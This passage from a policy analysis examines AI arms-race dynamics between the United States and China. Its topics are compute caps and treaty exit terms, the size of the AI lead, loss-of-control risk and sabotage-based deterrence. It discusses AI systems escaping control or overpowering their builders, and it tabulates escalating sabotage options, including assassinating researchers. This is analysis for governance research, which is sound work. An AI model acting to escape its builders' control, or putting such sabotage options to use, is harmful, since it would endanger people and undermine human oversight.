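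The withdrawal had larger effects later. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to evade American defences and blamed the end of the treaty for them. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger defence system, meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well.

### What exit clauses can do

Negotiators can make an agreement easier or harder to leave. An easy exit makes governments more willing to sign, because their view of the risks may change, but it gives the other parties less assurance. Finke reviewed the exit terms of nine treaties and found that none specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. The terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

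| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| NPT | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute this |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START | 10 years, then extended by 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
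| Paris Agreement on climate change | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |

The four weapons treaties signed since 1968 require a departing state to say that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have. Notice periods can be just as weak a constraint. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

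Some treaties can loosen their limits without ending. In 1936 Britain used a clause of the 1930 London treaty to keep five old cruisers that it was due to scrap. Japan later told the United States that it would keep one of its own in response. A new London treaty that year limited battleship guns to 14 inches, provided that the other signatories of the Washington naval treaty joined. Japan stayed out, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Conditions like these work well when everyone can see whether a state has met them, but it is much harder to see whether more powerful AI would be safe.

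### When to relax a limit on AI

Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute, then raises the cap in steps as the risks fall. One option is to raise it after a period without serious AI accidents. But a good record with today's systems is weak evidence about more powerful ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident deliberately. A council of experts might judge the risk better, but governments could disagree with its verdict and resent the loss of control.

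Finke therefore recommends starting the cap at once and settling the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The plan is modelled on the 1985 ozone treaty, which committed its members to research, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which added binding limits.

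This plan's weakness is that the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it. A leader that wanted to race could sign, reject every proposed condition and be free of the cap after five years. Keeping the cap until everyone agreed to change it would prevent this, but fewer governments would sign.

An expiry date also weakens the punishment for cheating, because a party loses less by wrecking an agreement that may soon end anyway. In the earlier example, two equal states each earn 5 a period from restraint and 3 from racing, and a cheat earns 8 once. In the last period before expiry, each state will still comply if it thinks the chance of permanent renewal is at least one in six. If cheating also brings a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 100, the chance of renewal has to be at least 87%, even though that prize is too small to break a permanent agreement.

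### Testing a four-month notice period

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that the legal scholars Koremenos and Nau studied require longer notice.

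This reasoning shows how long a departing member can tolerate waiting, but not how much warning the remaining members need. Suppose the leader gives notice and already has large data centres for running its AI products, which a cap on training would not forbid. It then needs only a training run of, say, three months, and the others have seven months between the notice and the new model. A laggard with suitable data centres could train a rival model in that time, though perhaps a worse one. A laggard that needed a year to build them would be at least five months too late. It would also help if one party's notice released every party on the same day, as in the Washington treaty, so that nobody had to wait out a second notice period.

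A faster breakout makes the notice period almost irrelevant. A state that expected a decisive advantage within three months of starting would have no reason to wait out a four-month notice period first. It could start in secret, with or without giving notice. If the others took two months to find out, they would have one month left to respond. They would depend on quick detection for protection, so monitoring would have to continue throughout the notice period. A longer notice period could make cheating more attractive, because a state would have to wait longer to leave honestly.

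The danger also grows with time. As algorithms improve, a given level of ability needs less computing power, so a smaller data centre might be enough for a breakout. Finke acknowledges that shorter construction times would change the calculation, and assumes that the parties have no way to shut down one another's chips. In that case, a great power would stay in the agreement, or wait out the notice period, mainly to protect its reputation. A state close to a decisive advantage may care less about its reputation because it no longer expects to need the others' trade or cooperation.

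## How large the AI lead is, and whether it could be decisive

Whether the United States could get close to a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead of China it is, how long it could stay ahead, and whether any lead in AI would let it defeat a country with nuclear weapons. Finke expects that small differences in the size of the lead may strongly affect governments' willingness to sign an AI agreement. Estimates of the lead differ by only a few months, but experts disagree deeply about what the United States could achieve with it.

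### Months ahead in models

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released that April and scored 144.9.

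That estimate only uses data through 2025, and China may have gained ground since. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But in November 2026 the technology writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a lead of three to six months.

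Comparisons of test scores make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentages like these can mislead when models score near the top of a test. A model that scores 92% is only three points behind one that scores 95%, but it makes 60% more mistakes.

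A general score can also hide differences in the skills that matter most to armed forces. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the benchmarks measured whether a model could turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

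These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, and sometimes they never release it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. In November 2026, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

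Suppose an American company releases a model six months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases an equivalent two months after finishing its own. If the releases were seven months apart, the companies would have finished the models 11 months apart. Outsiders know even less about what Chinese companies hold back, so the true gap could also be smaller than the gap between releases.

### Years ahead in computing power

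The American lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack estimates it at nine to one, the Hoover Institution essay at about seven to one, and the AI Futures Project at five to one. The AI Futures Project also estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) illustrate the difference in scale with a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

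Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

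China may not need to match the American total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that it only needs to gather enough chips for one company to keep up. This argument was more convincing when the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, since China's Horinger site now has nearly that much computing power. But xAI's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

But American computing power is divided among competing companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If China pooled its chips and the United States did not, the gap between the two countries' best-equipped projects would be even smaller.

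The hardware lead will probably last longer than any particular lead in models, because new chip factories take years to build and export controls limit the equipment China can buy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply for 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

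### How a small lead could grow

Even a seven-month lead could arguably decide a contest between great powers if AI systems do AI research. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, so the leading company may progress faster and faster.

The leading laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much research their AI systems can do. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

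These figures show rapid automation, but they do not measure how much faster research is going. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would go only twice as fast.

Suppose the laggard follows the leader's path exactly, always seven months behind. If research becomes ten times faster, the leader will make as much progress in those seven months as it once made in nearly six years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could bring a speed-up of about this size, compressing a decade of progress into a year or less.

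| Speed of research | Leader's extra progress with a seven-month gap | Leader's extra progress with a two-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 7 months | 2 months |
| 3 times as fast | 21 months | 6 months |
| 10 times as fast | 70 months | 20 months |

More computing power could also lengthen the gap itself, since it lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Each increase helps less than the last, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. At that rate, the laggard would need almost 23 months to repeat a year of the leader's work, and a seven-month gap would grow to nearly 18 months.

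The American lead in AI has not compounded so far. The United States has had far more computing power than China for years, but its lead in models has remained a matter of months. AI may have only recently become useful enough in research for compounding to begin. Chinese companies may also have been copying American advances about as fast as the extra computing power produced them.

### How a lead can leak away

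The trailing side can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. It can also steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, or the methods used to train it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight in these ways, and warns that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state.

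Copying matters more as research speeds up. With a tenfold speed-up, a seven-month gap would equal 70 months of progress at the earlier pace. If espionage cut the gap to two months, the laggard would be only 20 months of progress behind. A single theft would not keep the gap that small, because the stolen model would soon be out of date. The laggard would need lasting access, through a spy or a weakness in the laboratory's security.

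Keeping the best models private makes distillation much harder, because outsiders cannot collect the models' outputs, but the models can still be stolen. A government that wanted to preserve a lead would therefore have to worry about the laboratories' physical and network security as much as their research.

The American lead in the number of AI workers is harder to steal than the lead in model quality, because stolen weights do not come with the chips to run them. With equal models and nine times China's computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its computing power on research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left over as China.

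The leader can also lose time through its own mistakes. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, according to Parrack. A few such delays could use up much of a seven-month lead.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Patell and Guest name Aschenbrenner, and Hendrycks and colleagues, among those who claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and bring a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had far more modern weapons than a large Iraqi army and defeated it while losing few soldiers. He suggests that superintelligence could produce sensors that find hidden submarines, tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and much better missile defences.

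In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overpower its rivals. They expect those rivals to threaten sabotage before any state gains that control.

To escape retaliation, a state would have to disable several kinds of nuclear forces almost simultaneously. It would have to find every missile submarine at sea, follow them all until the attack began, and sink them before any could fire. AI could help pick a submarine's faint sound out of ocean noise, but it cannot analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up, so the attacker would also need sensors across huge areas of sea. If a rival had three submarines on patrol and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each, there would be a one-in-seven chance that at least one survived with all its missiles.

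Mobile missiles on land pose a different problem because they can move while an attacking missile is in flight. A launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour during a half-hour flight could end up anywhere within 25 kilometres of its starting point, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. To hit it, the attacker would need satellites or drones to track it continuously and send new directions to the missile. The defender could make tracking harder with tunnels, dummy launchers and unpredictable routes.

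Missile defences would have to stop every warhead that survived a first strike. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 99% of an arsenal that size and defences stopped 98% of the rest, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one warhead got through. That assumes each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but a single flaw in the defences, such as an inability to tell decoys from warheads, could let several through together.

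An attacker might instead try to stop the launch order from arriving. It would have to break into command networks that may have no connection to the internet, disable the backups, and be sure that both would work at the chosen moment. A government that feared such an attack could let commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. That would make the attack less useful and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

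### Why most specialists are doubtful

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. Everything would have to work the first time, against an opponent that could add decoys, vary its routines or disconnect its networks. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* Patell and Guest also cite Jim Mitre and colleagues, and a forthcoming study by Coates that finds sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive advantage.

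The sceptics have the better case on the methods described so far. An attacker would have to succeed at several difficult operations together, and would fail if a few of the defender's weapons survived. Even if AI did 70 months of research in seven, the attacker would still need time to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors, and a rival would probably notice some of that work.

The case against a decisive advantage is weaker for methods that nobody has thought of. Superintelligence would by definition be better than people at inventing weapons, so a list of known obstacles cannot rule out such an advantage. But that possibility is not evidence that a decisive advantage is likely. The United States would also have to be safe from Russia, which has a much larger nuclear arsenal than China, for its advantage to be decisive.

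A lead could still be extremely valuable without being decisive. Even a leader that could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival might win disputes over trade or distant territory, because the rival would be unlikely to risk nuclear war over them. In the earlier worked example, with an even chance of breakout, a prize only about a quarter larger than the value of restraint was enough to break an agreement. Nuclear deterrence may therefore prevent conquest but still leave a leader with good reason to race.

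### A discovery that few people can see

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

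A government that knew of such weaknesses before its rivals did might be able to read messages and enter systems that those rivals thought were secure. Public tests of AI models would not have revealed this advantage. The announcement therefore shows how a lead could have strategic value that outsiders cannot measure.

The findings do not show that anyone can defeat a nuclear deterrent, since being able to read a rival's messages does not mean being able to stop it from launching its missiles. The companies also saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

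Any advantage may also be brief. Two companies made the discovery independently, so a third might too, and the announcement gave every government a reason to replace its older cryptography.

### When belief matters more than the facts

A government has to decide whether to accept limits before it knows how much its lead is worth. In May 2026 Anthropic described a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead" and called for tighter controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies those controls would hurt, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that this kind of confidence is dangerous because it focuses on what puts the United States ahead today and neglects how China will use its strengths as the technology changes.

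In the earlier example, a leader with a 10% chance of winning the race each period refused to sign if the prize exceeded about 72. Suppose nuclear deterrence limits the true prize to 40, so the leader would do better to sign. If it wrongly believes there is a one-in-twenty chance that the prize is 1,000, the prize it expects on average rises to 88 and it refuses. This leader would sign only if Fearon's argument persuaded it almost completely.

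The laggard may make a similar mistake in the other direction, by overestimating how closely American companies work with their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the superhuman Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A secret discovery reported only to Washington could strengthen that impression, even if the discovery had little military value.

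Patell and Guest think a frightened government might develop AI more recklessly to keep up, or even risk a preventive war. Specialists disagree about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, and that faster and more open progress might reduce that danger. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Faster progress would also give a country that is behind less time to check its fears. If it waited for proof that the United States could disarm it, the proof might come too late, so it might act on a mistaken suspicion.

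## Dangers that could hold a leader back: losing control of AI, and sabotage by rivals

Writers on AI policy have proposed two reasons why a leader might stop short of superintelligence even if it had nothing to fear from its rivals' AI. It could lose control of the system it was building, and being ahead would not protect it from that. Its rivals could also sabotage the project before it succeeded.

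### Why winning might not be safe

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

One danger is war, because China might attack American data centres and chip factories if it thought the United States was about to gain such an advantage. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but such large data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they still expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Katzke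 and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

The winner might also lose control of its own system. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave its builders little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for a decisive advantage makes losing control more likely and its consequences worse, but they take no position on how likely it is.

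If the system stayed under control, the few people who controlled it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. They might be able to carry out a coup, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

This argument is strongest against a leader that is sure AI would give it a decisive advantage. It applies much less to a leader that expects a smaller advantage, because a weaker system is less able to overpower its builders and gives rivals less reason to start a war.

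### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this view with payoffs like these for one state:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

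A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is really a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Their example has these payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
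| Race | 2 | 1 |

Here each state does best by copying its rival. If both hold back, neither has a reason to cheat, but if each expects the other to race, both will. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect. But this depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

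Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and adjust it in two steps. They first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone is still worth 4. They then cut that figure to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A state facing a restrained rival now gets 3 whether it races or not, so it has no reason to prefer either choice. To restrain a leader, then, a danger has to threaten a state that races alone, not just make a race between two states worse.

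The risk of losing control of AI could hold a leader back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how high that risk would have to be. Suppose a state that races alone has a chance p of disaster and otherwise wins, while a joint pause leaves things as they are. Pausing is better if p is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. The risk must exceed 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The harm from losing to a rival affects how sure a state must be that its rival will pause too, but not this threshold.

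Other models still treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Their basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. Countries can choose only how fast to go, so the model cannot show whether they would agree to stop.

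### Who has to believe in the danger

The danger of losing control of AI will restrain a leader only if the leader takes it seriously and doubts that its own precautions are enough. The laggard also has to know that the leader is worried, because in a trust dilemma the laggard will hold back only if it expects the leader to.

The heads of the leading laboratories say they take the danger seriously. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

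These companies are still building more powerful systems despite believing in a risk of about 10%. OpenAI's cancelled release in September 2026 is better evidence of caution than any statement, because the company gave something up. But a company can cancel a release and keep using and improving the model internally, so the cancellation shows caution about selling a system more than about building one.

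Governments have expressed concern too. Twenty-eight countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, and according to the LessWrong essay, China's president, Xi Jinping, mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in a recent speech. Such statements are easy to make, and they have not replaced talk of competition. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2026 the Commerce Department was still promising continued American leadership.

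Public opinion may matter more than official statements. In a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In 1921 the United States offered to limit its navy partly because Congress would not pay for a larger one. Voters could similarly restrain an AI leader even if its officials were confident of winning safely.

A leader that trusts its own precautions is much harder to restrain. Suppose American officials think their companies have a 5% chance of losing control of superintelligence, while Chinese companies have a 40% chance. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing is worthwhile at any risk below 10%, so the United States would race even if it were certain that China would pause. If it expected China to go ahead anyway, racing would look like the responsible choice, because Chinese companies would be more likely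 to lose control. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They accept that a state concerned with its own survival would then go ahead.

The laggard may also doubt that the leader is really afraid. A leader that wanted its rival to slow down would issue the same warnings whether or not it believed them, and the American government that warns Chinese officials is also restricting China's supply of chips. Racing shapes a rival's expectations more than warnings do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 finding by Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments suggested it was racing for artificial general intelligence. They worry that American racing could lead China to start the race that the United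 States fears.

### When the laggard gambles

A cautious leader may still face a reckless laggard because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, developing powerful AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when a state will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it goes ahead without knowing how to make the technology safe.

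A laggard with little hope of winning has less reason to gamble than one that is almost level. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose the race unless it uses a risky system now. The system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would do the laggard 100 units of harm, a 40% chance of winning the race, and a 50% chance of losing it anyway. The gamble is worthwhile if losing the race would do the laggard more than 20 units of harm. If the chance of winning is only 10%, and the chance of losing rises to 80%, losing would have to do more than 50 units of harm.

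The model predicts that shared risk falls when a capable and hostile laggard catches up, because the laggard no longer has to gamble. This complicates the case for chip controls. They may make the world safer if they leave China far behind, but more dangerous if they keep it close enough to have a chance of winning and too far behind to win carefully. The paper also finds that making a risky technology somewhat safer can encourage states to use it, which may cancel the benefit.

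Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. However, they were playing a game, and governments have far more to lose.

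*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a case called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. By the paper's formulas, the frontrunner in the earlier example, with its 88% chance of winning, would pause alone if losing control were at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would keep racing until losing control was about 3.6 times as bad. When only the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader accepts this because pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, since the model assumes that only a winner that raced can cause one. Few governments would knowingly let a rival triple its chances to reduce that risk.

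Some states may fear defeat so much that no other danger can restrain them. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that regards coming second as an infinite loss will rationally give up safety for speed.

### A threat against the project

If a lagging state cannot rely on fear of AI to restrain the leader, it could threaten sabotage instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to give one state sole control of superintelligence. They think states would make such threats anyway, and that clearer rules would make the threats less dangerous.

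MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens the AI project itself before anyone has attacked, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a country's cities in retaliation for an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A laggard could use MAIM without the leader's consent and without good AI of its own. But the leader would be vulnerable only until its project succeeded, since a decisive advantage would presumably let it stop further attacks.

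The threat works only if rivals can see what the leader is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are large and give off a lot of heat, and that most laboratories are poorly protected against foreign spies. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are doing research or answering customers' questions. Rivals would need spies, hackers or inspectors to find that out.

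*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for the threat of sabotage to work, projects would also have to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and other private groups, but open enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another's work.

A state could start with mild attacks and move to more severe ones if the leader ignored them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the possibilities roughly in order of severity:

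| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Disrupt a training run or a data centre |
| Covert sabotage | Hire local criminals to cut cables or damage power connections |
| Assassination | Kill leading AI researchers |
| Conventional strike | Destroy data centres and power supplies with missiles |
| Nuclear attack | Strike AI facilities, or explode a weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics |

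The early steps serve partly to warn the leader that it has gone too far, while there is still time to negotiate.

### Would the threat work?

Several critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave in or was sabotaged for refusing, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state, force it to spend money on protection and perhaps push it towards less dangerous methods. This is plausible, but the leader would then be held back by force, and only for as long as the attacks kept working.

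Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. Delaney notes that the United States could build up its computing power so gradually that China would never see an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

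A national blackout, though, is a single event that everyone would notice, while the automation of research is gradual. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, and it is hard to say at what percentage a rival should attack. The rival would look like the aggressor if it attacked too early, but might be too late if it waited for certainty.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals would have months or years under most projections, and that states could set the limit earlier if necessary. An earlier limit would give more warning, but it would also forbid more of the work companies already do and profit from, so a leader would have more reason to reject it.

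The leader might also protect its project by moving it underground or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would be difficult, would take time and money away from research, and would warn rivals of the leader's intentions. They are probably right about the next few years. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could delay AI but not stop it permanently. They also point out that if computer security became strong enough to defeat hackers and saboteurs, rivals would be left with only missiles, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre was being used for could start a war.

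To keep the milder options available, the leader would have to leave itself exposed on purpose. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of computer security. The superpowers accepted a similar exposure in the ABM Treaty, which the United States left once its rival had weakened and its own technology had improved. An AI leader has another reason to refuse such exposure, because the weaknesses that allow sabotage also let a rival steal its models. MAIM would therefore better suit a leader that had already decided not to seek a decisive advantage than one that still wanted it.

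Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without MAIM. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports this, since they predict attacks on data centres even without an agreed system of deterrence. But preparing for sabotage could also make an attack more likely where a government would otherwise have done nothing. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because there the attacker was the stronger state, whereas a laggard that attacked the United States would have to expect retaliation from a stronger, nuclear-armed country.

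Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to restrain the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a result can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is fairly likely.

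### What restraint would look like

A laggard can warn the leader about losing control of AI, but it cannot make the leader afraid of it. It can threaten sabotage on its own if it has the means and is willing to risk retaliation, but a leader that thinks the threat is a bluff will not hold back.

Each danger could also affect the other. A leader that already feared its own project would lose less by stopping, so it would be more likely to give in to a rival's threat of sabotage. But a leader that feared an attack might hide its work and hurry to finish, leaving less time to make the system safe.

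The best evidence that fear of losing control restrains a leader would be a leader stopping a project it could have finished, such as a large training run or the full automation of research, while a rival was close behind. Records of the discussion would have to show that this fear was the reason, because a shortage of chips, high costs or pressure from voters could also make a leader stop. The evidence would be stronger if the leader kept to its decision after the rival released a better model.

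Successful deterrence is harder to recognise because the attack never happens. If a leader slowed down soon after a private warning or a small cyberattack, that would be good evidence that deterrence had worked, especially if the leader also left its data centres exposed when it could afford to protect them. Moving them underground would instead suggest that it believed the threat and had decided to defend against it.

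## What a leader can offer: shared technology and binding promises

A leader that intends to keep developing its technology could still avoid a dangerous race by giving the laggard a reason to drop out. It could share enough of the technology that the laggard would gain more by holding back than by competing. It could also promise not to use its lead to destroy the laggard, and try to make that promise believable.

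### Paying a rival with knowledge

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a trade of technology for restraint in *The IAEA Solution*. Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader's is larger. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may add to its stock. Discoveries are useful at once, and one will eventually prove to be a milestone that ends the race. The state that reaches it gains a large prize, and the other takes a loss. Nobody knows how far away the milestone is. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

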